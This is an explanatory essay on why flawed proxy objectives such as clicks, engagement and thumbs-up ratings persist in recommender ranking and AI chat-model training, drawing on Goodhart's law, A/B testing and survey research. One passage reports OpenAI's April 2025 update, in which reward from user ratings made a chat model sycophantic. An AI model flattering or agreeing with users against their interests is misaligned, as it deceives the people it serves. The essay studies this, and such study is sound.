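# Why flawed proxy objectives persist in recommender systems and AI training

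## What is a proxy objective, and where does it sit in a recommender or an AI model?

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people set a system or a team to increase in place of what they want, which is called the target. Recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees on services such as YouTube, Facebook and X, use proxy objectives, and so does the training of AI chat models. In both cases, the target is something like serving people well. Engineers can't measure that directly, so they count clicks, return visits or thumbs-up ratings instead.

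*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the simple example of a basketball coach who drafts players by height alone. The target is a winning team, and height is the proxy because it is quick to measure and tall players tend to be better at the game. In a video feed, the target might be to show viewers videos they are glad to have watched. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a mathematical study of recommenders, similarly defines an item's true value as the value a user would give it after some thought rather than on impulse. The proxy might be whether the viewer clicks or how many minutes the video plays.

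Clicks and minutes are forms of engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. The paper grew out of a day-long workshop with academics and people from seven large platforms. It distinguishes engagement from retention, which is whether users keep coming back, usually measured by daily or monthly active users. For example, a misleading thumbnail can get a user to click but make them less likely to return the following week.

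*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), written in part by people who build such systems, defines engagement as a proxy, a set of behaviours "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can be loose. Cunningham and colleagues point out that someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may be responding to the awards, the artist or the dress. The user and the platform also don't always want the same thing. Retention comes close to what a platform wants, but for the user it is only a proxy for value, since people also return to things they would rather give up.

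### How a proxy fails

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Goodhart's law now refers to the general tendency of a measure to track its target less well once people optimise it.

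The harm from optimizing a proxy measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. If such disagreements are common enough, a search for the highest scores mostly finds cases where they occur.

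A proxy can fail because it only partly measures the goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) writes the simplest case as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. Selecting for high M favors both high G and noise that happens to raise the score. If the goal and the noise follow bell curves of equal width, an item that scores four points above average on M is expected to be only two points above average on G. Selection still helps, but less than the scores suggest, and a statistician who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust for it.

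Discounting the measure does not help when it and the goal merely share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training that optimizes a learned score too hard, uses answer length as an example. Suppose long answers tend to be better only because informative answers are usually longer. Selecting for length then makes answers longer without improving them.

Optimisation can also push a system into cases where the proxy no longer tracks the target, even if it does in ordinary cases. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was designed for, so its readings are most misleading in the worst storms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020 that found something similar. When Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, they rated posts with very high reach,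 especially the top one or two per cent, "bad" more often than average and "good" less often. If popularity were only a noisy measure of quality, the most-seen posts would still have been rated at least average.

Some of those posts may have spread because of the remaining kind of failure, in which people game the proxy. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn high engagement. Gaming differs from noise because the people who profit from the measure adapt when the company changes it.

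### Inside the ranking formula

In a recommender the proxy takes the form of a ranking formula, a weighted sum of predictions. Twitter published its formula in March 2023, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The core is the same today at X, as Twitter is now called. When a user opens the feed, the system works through these steps:

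1. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts.
2. For each post, a machine-learned model estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author and so on.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the posts by their totals.

X now makes about sixty predictions for every post, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code that the company released in August 2026. X sums these into a score, then makes some adjustments. For instance, the second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, so that one person cannot fill the feed.

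In that release, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply had a weight of 5. The table applies those weights to two posts with invented probabilities, then lowers the reply weight to 2.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 5 | Score, reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| A provocative question about an election | 5% | 5% | 0.275 | 0.125 |

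The election question ranks first with the published weights. If the reply weight is lowered to 2, the photo ranks first instead, and the order changes at 3.125. The user, the posts and the predictions stay the same.

The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. A predicted report to the moderators had a weight of −234. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny, and without a large weight it would never affect the order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weight does not mean one report cancels 468 likes, although some readers interpreted it that way.

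No calculation yields the right weights. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) starts from the difficulty of writing down an objective that properly trades off clicks, favourites, retweets and replies, and tests a way to infer value from the behaviour of millions of Twitter users. Companies therefore keep adjusting their weights. Narayanan noted that Twitter stored its weights apart from the rest of the code because staff changed them so often. Based on figures in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply counted for 54 times as much as a like in 2023. By August 2026 the ratio was ten, but the prediction models had also changed, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable.

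One reader of X's public code, Peter Mick, reported more recent changes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (December 2026). He listed five successive weights for a predicted "not interested", from −43.2 in August to −55.72. He also found labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note in the code that predicted replies would no longer count towards such a post's ranking. The public version lacks one switch, so he could not confirm that the rule is live. If it is, X has responded to gaming by patching the proxy while still treating replies as worth predicting.

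Training a chat model relies on a weighing similar to the one a recommender uses to sort posts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of scores called reward signals, and updates the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. OpenAI's signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Some signals at AI labs come from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. The relative weights of the signals shape the chat model's behaviour. They are slower to correct than a feed's ranking weights, because a lab has to train the model again before users notice a change, while X can change a number and reorder everyone's next feed.

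### Four levels of objective

A platform can "maximise engagement" in several senses, because a company has objectives well above its ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of objectives, two of which rely on experiments. An A/B test gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their metrics. A launch metric is a number from such a test that the company uses to decide, usually after one or two weeks, whether to release a change to everyone. A holdout is a group of users whom the company keeps on the old version for months or years to detect effects that a short test would miss.

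The table sets their levels beside the nearest equivalents at an AI lab, which follow OpenAI's account except for the business goals.

| Level | At a recommender | At an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Revenue, number of users |
| Team goals, measured against a holdout over 6–12 months | Change in views, active users and quality | No counterpart in OpenAI's account |
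| Launch metrics | Change in clicks, views and quality over 1–2 weeks | Release tests: test sets, expert and safety checks, small A/B tests |
| Ranking formula | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Weighted reward signals in training |

OpenAI also uses proxies to evaluate its models. It says it treats its test sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, as a proxy for how useful a model is. Its A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

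A company can change one level without changing the others. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. This changed the ranking formula for one kind of content and required no new company goal or launch metric. OpenAI changed the bottom level in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals for an update to its GPT-4o model. Its release tests still had no check for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests.

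Objectives at different levels can conflict by design. Most platforms give weight in their ranking formulas to quality scores, such as a classifier's estimate that a post is clickbait, and accept some loss of engagement in the short run. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues report generally believed that many of these scores raise retention in the long run. A platform may therefore rank less by engagement because it still pursues daily active users. A company that announces it has "moved beyond engagement" may have changed only its formula and still be pursuing engagement at every level above it.

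Suppose executives declare user well-being the company's goal, but launch reviewers still judge changes by whether clicks rose over two weeks. Engineers can propose any terms they like for the ranking formula, but reviewers will reject those that reduce clicks. When the stated goal, the launch metric and the ranking formula conflict, the proxy that matters is the one used to decide what launches.

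A flawed proxy persists when people inside the organisation know about the flaw and the proxy still determines what the system shows, what training rewards or what the company releases. This excludes flaws that nobody has noticed and metrics that stay on a dashboard but no longer affect any decision. OpenAI's April 2025 update is a small and not entirely clear case of persistence. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and some expert testers said that the new model felt slightly off, though none named sycophancy as the reason. The company released the model because its results on the test sets and the A/B test looked good, then began to withdraw it within days.

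Keeping a flawed proxy objective is not always a mistake. In 2020, researchers moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a roughly chronological feed. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Average time spent also fell by 20% and 10%, respectively, over three months, though that alone might only mean that the feed was less compelling. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the ordinary feed's formula included quality scores, so the comparison does not show that ranking by engagement alone is better than a chronological feed. Still, people who knew the formula's faults had a reason to keep it over the simplest alternative.

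## Why is a better target hard to specify and costly to measure?

A company that wants to replace clicks with a better target has to specify that target precisely enough for engineers to act on it. It also has to measure progress often and accurately enough to make decisions. The company may fail to specify the target even with unlimited data, and if everyone does agree on a target, attempts to measure progress toward it may still fail.

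### What people choose and what they want

Engineers usually infer what users want from what users do, an assumption economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this assumption misleads even a company that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping the host would put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

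Their model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats only the reflective self's gains as the user's welfare. Items arrive one at a time. After each one there is a probability q that the reflective self still has something to gain from continuing. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive self, and then the user moves on to the next item regardless. If v is the average value of an item and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing, the expected results of a session are:

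- Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the time the user is glad to spend, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps the session going.

In an invented example, v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, so a session lasts five items and yields a welfare of 5. Better videos might raise q to 0.875, which lengthens the session to eight items and raises welfare to 8. More compulsive videos might instead raise p to 0.75 and leave q at 0.8. The session again lasts eight items, but welfare falls to 2. A company that logs only session length can't tell these changes apart. If p rises to five sixths, the session reaches ten items and welfare falls to zero. If p rises further, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, sessions are always longest when the user's welfare is zero.

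The company could learn something by also counting how many people visit at all, since compulsive content lengthens sessions but drives some users away. But this doesn't justify a simple rule against compulsive content, because the same videos may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching.

Users report clicking on things they don't want. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864 about what they call tolerance. This happens when someone opens a video or product page out of curiosity and continues after realising that it doesn't interest them. Most systems record this as a successful click. When the researchers relabelled such clicks in the training data of a video platform with millions of users, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. This suggests that the raw clicks had overstated people's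 interest, although retention is itself only a proxy for how well users are served.

A more direct test is to ask people about the posts an algorithm picks for them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

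Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the tweets in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary.) But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological timeline's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the service, so for politics in particular, what people did conflicted with what they said they wanted.

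Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people say they want, reordering each person's roughly twenty tweets according to their answers. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets from the other political side. Most of the hostility it removed was aimed at the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The pool was small, and half of it came from the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better. The researchers could also avoid the side effect by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, but that adds a value of their own to the users' stated wishes.

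The good of users and the good of society also conflicted in a larger experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Each person got either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative, which added news from 95 credible and politically varied outlets, reduced polarisation, measured by how people felt about each party's supporters, by 0.044 standard deviations. But it also lowered people's ratings of their experience on the platforms by 0.068 standard deviations. Whether a company counts that alternative as an improvement depends on which of the two measures it chooses.

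### Why no objective covers every case

Even after a company has settled whose judgement counts, it can't write down everything that judgement would require. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one, because nobody foresees every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court can't verify everything that matters. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten.

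Objectives for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In their example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't cover vases. Law, custom and the fear of losing the job would lead a human worker to walk around the vase even if the contract didn't cover it, but a ranking formula has nothing comparable to fall back on.

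Chat models have the same problem. A complete objective would have to correctly score every possible response to every possible prompt, and *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that there are far too many responses for anyone to specify such an objective.

Adding a measurable term to an objective can even make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on economists' work about jobs with several parts. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. If a garage pays mechanics for each completed repair, they have a reason to recommend repairs that the car doesn't need. The best contract may therefore reward the measurable part weakly, or not at all. This is an argument for giving predicted clicks less weight in a feed, even before anyone has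 a good measure of what clicks leave out. But a formula with no weights at all can't rank posts, whereas a teacher on a fixed salary still has other reasons to teach well.

Any replacement objective would have its own gaps, so finding a flaw in the current one is not enough to justify a switch. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose, releasing a rough objective that they plan to revise after seeing how the system behaves.

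### What survey answers measure

The obvious way to find out whether people value what they see is to ask them. In an item-level survey, a sample of users answers a question about one item, such as whether a post was worth their time. Random sampling can make the responses more representative than engagement data, in which a small fraction of users often accounts for most of the clicks and comments. Surveys are also harder for outsiders to game.

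Users' answers depend on the question, however. People at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that users often give quite different answers about whether a post angers them and whether it would anger others, or about whether they like it and whether it is "good for the world". On a five-point scale, most people choose four or five. YouTube responded to this kind of bunching with a scale from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding".

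Companies have some freedom to get the survey result they want by changing the wording of the question. Platforms have experimented with wording to find questions whose answers match their existing quality scores, and a company can use an innocuous question to justify a controversial decision to demote some kinds of post. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook had already decided roughly what it wanted to demote and picked a question to match, so the survey did not provide an independent target.

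Users also answer questions about only a tiny share of items, so a platform that wants to rank by survey answers has to train a model to predict the missing ones. One platform in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), though some did better. Several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects than for others, for example when comparing cats and politics. Milli and colleagues found that a better signal was most needed for politics.

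Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of these surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive", so those platforms may be ahead of the rest of the industry.

### How many answers a test needs

Before releasing a change, a company would also like to know whether it leaves users better off overall. This is difficult to measure mainly because the effects are small. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even significant changes to ranking have typically moved broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. Facebook asked users whether they were satisfied with its products and whether they thought the company cared about them. An internal document from 2020 described such sentiment metrics as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

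A standard formula, set out in *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023), gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups. If d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, then

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The two numbers in brackets set the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real effect at 80%. Because d is squared, an effect one fifth as large requires 25 times as many answers. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that 5% of invited people complete the survey.

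| Effect (standard deviations) | Completed answers per group | Invitations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 126,000 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 430,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 3.1 million |

The middle row is the average drop in polarisation that Stray and colleagues found across their five alternative feeds. They detected it with fewer people than the formula requires, partly because they measured how much each participant's answers changed from the start, which removes much of the ordinary variation between people. Learning about this one outcome still took a lot of work. The first survey drew 16,823 responses, the second 5,700 and the last 3,739. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being.

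Clicks are much easier to study because the platform logs them for everyone in the test. With 3.1 million people in each group, the same formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 0.002 standard deviations for clicks, against 0.01 for a survey that 5% of them complete. A change in ranking also usually affects clicks more than how people feel about their lives. Sending more survey invitations doesn't remove the bias that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. Stray and colleagues found no significant difference between the people who dropped out and those who stayed, but a company can't assume the same of every survey it runs.

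Narrower questions are easier to work with. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but that general well-being was very hard to change. Similarly, when Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of negative social comparison (feeling worse after comparing oneself with others) fell by 2%, with no detectable change in general well-being. A company can therefore measure progress on specific harms at a reasonable cost if it knows which harms to ask about.

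Even a very large test would miss some effects. Creators have little reason to change what they post if a platform changes the feeds of a few thousand people, but they may make different things if it changes everyone's. An experiment that finds no effect on polarisation or well-being therefore doesn't show that the ranking formula has none.

### When a click beats a survey

Clicks may work better than a survey for choosing individual posts, even if the survey question is the right one. Suppose a platform picks the top 1% of items by some signal, and that the signal and the items' true value both follow bell curves. The chosen items will then be better than average by 2.67 standard deviations times the signal's correlation with true value. The following numbers are illustrative, except for the 0.2 that the platform at the workshop reported.

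- Clicks have a correlation of 0.3 with value. Choosing by clicks gains 2.67 × 0.3 = 0.80 standard deviations.
- Survey answers have a correlation of 0.8 with value, but the platform has only predicted answers, which have a correlation of 0.2 with real ones. If the predictions are related to value only through the answers, choosing by them gains 2.67 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.43.

If the platform could get a real answer about every item, the survey would easily beat clicks, with a gain of 2.14. But the platform has to rely on predicted answers, which are so inaccurate that clicks do better, even though the survey asks about the right thing and clicks measure the wrong one. An engineer who keeps clicks in this case isn't ignoring users' interests. For the survey to match clicks, the correlation between predicted and real answers would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.375.

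A platform can also combine both signals. If the click and survey signals are unrelated to each other, their best weighted sum gains 0.91, more than either gains alone. A survey signal too weak to replace a formula can therefore still be worth adding to it. Platforms that use survey predictions in ranking generally combine them with engagement. The section "Which measurements can stand in for a better target?" covers ways to better predict survey answers and slow outcomes.

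### Where the calculation breaks down

The result depends on the assumed correlation between clicks and value. If that correlation is below 0.16, the survey predictions perform better. An average across all items can also hide large differences between topics. Clicks might be a good guide to the value of cookery videos but a poor guide to the value of political posts, in which case it would make sense to rank the two differently.

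The assumption of bell curves is more serious. Some quantities have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values occur far more often than a bell curve predicts. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, usually only one of them is extreme. A post may therefore have an enormous click score because of an enormous error, such as a thumbnail that almost nobody can resist, and be no better than the average post. The paper proves that in many cases the true value falls to zero as optimisation of the proxy goes to its limit. In other cases, the errors are mild enough that the true value grows without bound.

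When a measure's errors have heavy enough tails, the strong form of Goodhart's law applies, and among the top items a higher score tends to mean a worse result on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for how selective one can safely be in that case. A measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal would justify discarding only the bottom half or so. Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no click signal or survey comes near. The rule is cautious, and in another of their heavy-tailed examples the problem appears only when selection is far stricter.

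El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions gradually change what the user wants. The designers' measure of satisfaction underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure had a 0.8 correlation with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version that did best on the measure scored only 986 for true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this toy example as strong evidence about real platforms, but it does show that a high correlation across ordinary cases is a poor guide to the most extreme one. Switching from clicks to surveys wouldn't remove the problem, because survey predictions can have heavy-tailed errors too, but selecting less aggressively might.

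Harm to a few people is also hard to detect in an average. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% average change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. If a change makes 1% of users worse off by half a standard deviation, which is a large effect, and doesn't affect anyone else, the average effect is 0.005 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 628,000 completed answers in each group. If the company already knew who was at risk and surveyed only them, 63 in each group would be enough. Similarly, YouTube researchers worked on reducing the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than the average user's exposure.

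Benefits can be just as concentrated in a small group of users. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform where most users prefer popular items and a small minority would get great value from niche ones. Engagement measures only whether a user picks something, not how much they enjoy it, so the policy that maximises engagement never shows niche items. An alternative policy offers each user one popular and one niche item, and drops the niche item if the user's choices suggest that they aren't in the minority. Without measuring value, this policy raises users' total value by 53% and reduces engagement by 0.12% on a platform that gives future visits nearly as much weight as present ones. The reduction in engagement is 10.6% if the platform counts only the present visit.

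## How do A/B tests and team goals keep a metric in place?

Engineers who know that clicks are a poor guide to what users value still have to get their changes through a launch review. The review usually goes like this:

1. A team builds a change, such as a lower rank for posts that look like clickbait.
2. The team runs an A/B test of the change for one or two weeks.
3. Reviewers look at the launch metrics that the company agreed on beforehand.
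4. If those metrics rise or hold steady, the company releases the change to everyone. If they fall by more than the reviewers will accept, the team reworks the change or drops it.

Facebook applied a rule of this kind in April 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, asked Mark Zuckerberg to remove a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook was already reducing the boost for political and health posts, after early tests showed that this slowed the spread of false content. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes a memo in which Stepanov wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", was Facebook's weighted count of comments, reshares and similar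 actions. Under that rule, no reduction in false content could make up for a material loss of interactions.

Such a rule misses slow or unmeasured effects, so it stops changes with such benefits and lets through changes with such costs. Reviewers may suspect a cost but have no measurement of it to weigh against the metric. This happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when good test results outweighed a few testers' unease.

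Losses in users' welfare can add up without being detectable in any single test. Suppose the effects of a company's proposed changes on clicks and on users' welfare have a correlation of −0.2. If the company releases every change that raises clicks, the average release lowers welfare by 0.16 standard deviations of the welfare effects across all proposals. After a hundred releases, the expected loss is 16 standard deviations. If the correlation were zero, the releases would leave welfare unchanged on average. Cunningham and colleagues report that many participants in their workshop had found large negative correlations between engagement and quality scores, especially for political and health posts. Those correlations are across posts rather than product changes, but they make a negative correlation across product changes plausible.

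### When the early result points the wrong way

Cunningham and colleagues describe two experiments in which the early effect on activity later reversed. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that demote clickbait and similar posts. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more post views, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

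The table shows what would have happened if each company had released any change that raised activity in the first two weeks. Facebook's experiment counts here as a proposal to remove the quality terms, and activity at two weeks is assumed to have moved in the same direction as at the first published reading.

| Proposal | Early result | Decision under the rule | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality terms | Views up about 0.4% at one month | Release | Less activity after two years |
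| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% at three weeks | Reject | More watch time after three months |

The rule gives the wrong answer in both cases, even for a company that cares only about activity. Neither company followed it. Facebook kept the quality terms for everyone else, and YouTube left its demotion in place long enough to see watch time recover. Two cases aren't enough to show how often early results reverse, especially since people are more likely to retell a surprising reversal than a result that held up.

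Clickbait could produce this pattern. Suppose it raises clicks per visitor by 1% but causes an extra 0.1% of users to stop visiting each week. Total weekly clicks would be up 0.8% after two weeks, back to their old level in the tenth week, and down 4.1% after a year.

The two-week test would also be much better at detecting the gain in clicks than the loss of visitors. If the standard deviation of clicks is twice their average, the sample-size formula from the previous section requires about 630,000 users per group to detect the 1% rise. The number of visitors has fallen by only 0.2% by the end of the test. If half of all users visit in a given week, detecting that fall requires about 3.9 million users per group. A test with a million users per group would probably show a significant rise in clicks and no significant change in visits.

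Running the test for longer helps if the effect grows, as it does here, but it doesn't always make the estimate more precise. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, found that for several key metrics at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, the margin of error on the percentage change did not shrink as a test went on. A company would then need more users in the test, and it has a limited number to divide among its experiments. The section "Which measurements can stand in for a better target?" describes how Google estimated some slow effects of advertising.

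Reviewers also have reason to doubt a team that promises a recovery. In one Bing test, a key metric started well below the control group's and climbed for four days. Extending that trend in a straight line made the effect positive by the sixth day, which might suggest that users were starting to like the feature. Kohavi and colleagues warn that such trends often appear even when users are not starting to like a feature. YouTube's watch time did recover, but a reviewer could not have known from the first three weeks that it would.

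### The case for testing

The main alternative to experiments is the judgement of the people who build the product, which is often wrong. Only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metrics they were designed to improve, according to Kohavi and colleagues. They also cite about 12,000 experiments at Google in 2009, of which about 10% led to business changes. If a company released every change whose supporters promised long-term benefits, it would release many bad ones.

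Experimenters tend to respond to a bad launch metric by choosing a better one. A company judges experiments by its overall evaluation criterion, which is often a weighted combination of several metrics. This choice can go badly wrong. When a bug in a Bing experiment gave users very poor search results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the ordinary results were so bad. Bing's executives had set long-term goals for its share of all searches and for revenue per search. A team that judged experiments by the nearest short-term equivalents, queries and revenue per user, would have concluded that it should make search results worse.

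To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into three parts:

Queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries is the product of the number of users, sessions per user and queries per session, where a session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users is no use in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many users go in each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a user who makes fewer queries may have found the answer quickly or given up. Bing made sessions per user a key component of its criterion for evaluating tests, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

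A criterion of this kind can improve a product and still make money. In a test that Bing described on its blog, adding extra links to adverts raised revenue but worsened the user metrics, probably because the adverts took up more space. After the team reduced the average number of adverts per search, the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, and the overall effect on users was neutral.

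Bing could catch that problem because it had a metric that detected it. Sessions per user is a more convincing measure for a search engine than for a video feed. People come to a search engine with a task and can easily use a competitor for the next one, whereas they may return to a feed out of habit. Kohavi and colleagues have to assume that a better experience brings in more users over time, because a controlled experiment can't measure that effect.

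### What creators do after the launch

Even with a good criterion, an A/B test measures only how users respond to existing posts. Both groups see posts from the same pool, so the test misses how creators adapt after a full launch.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game between two or more creators. Each makes one item and chooses how much quality (q) to put into it and how many cheap tricks (g), such as sensational wording. The platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among those the user would be willing to consume. The chosen creator gets a payoff of 1, and every creator pays the cost of making an item. In the simplest version:

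- Engagement = q + g
- Benefit to the user = q − g/t + α
- Cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the user's benefit from an item that took no effort to make, and γ, which is less than 1, is the effort that tricks take relative to quality. A user refuses any item with a negative benefit.

Suppose t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1, and two creators each spend 0.65. One spends it all on quality, which produces engagement of 0.65 and a user benefit of 1.65. The other chooses q = 0.5 and g = 1.5, which produces engagement of 2 and a user benefit of zero. A platform that ranks by engagement recommends the second item, which leaves the user no better off than doing something else.

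The second creator could not just add more tricks, because the user would refuse the item unless its quality also rose. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users have the same tolerance and adding tricks takes money or effort, items with more tricks have at least as much quality as items with fewer. This would explain why good articles also have clickbait headlines. They also prove that in the simple version above, ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than recommending acceptable items at random if users are alike and α is positive. Creators have no reason to use tricks when recommendations are random. When users differ, either policy can be better for them.

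With a fixed pool of items, ranking by engagement gets the most engagement by definition, so a small A/B test of ranking by quality would show a loss. But Immorlica and colleagues construct a case, with two creators, free tricks and many kinds of user, in which ranking by quality for everyone produces more engagement because creators invest more in quality. The A/B test would then lead even a company that wanted only engagement to choose the wrong ranking. If all users have the same tolerance for tricks, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. The comparison also assumes that the platform can observe quality, which in practice it can only estimate.

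The evidence from real posts is more limited. Immorlica and colleagues used answers that Milli's team had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They took how angry a tweet's author seemed as a proxy for tricks, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation between anger and likes was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, where it was close to zero for non-political tweets. The positive correlations fit the model, but likes are a form of engagement, so the same correlations would also appear if anger simply attracted likes. The data do not test the model's results about users' welfare or total engagement.

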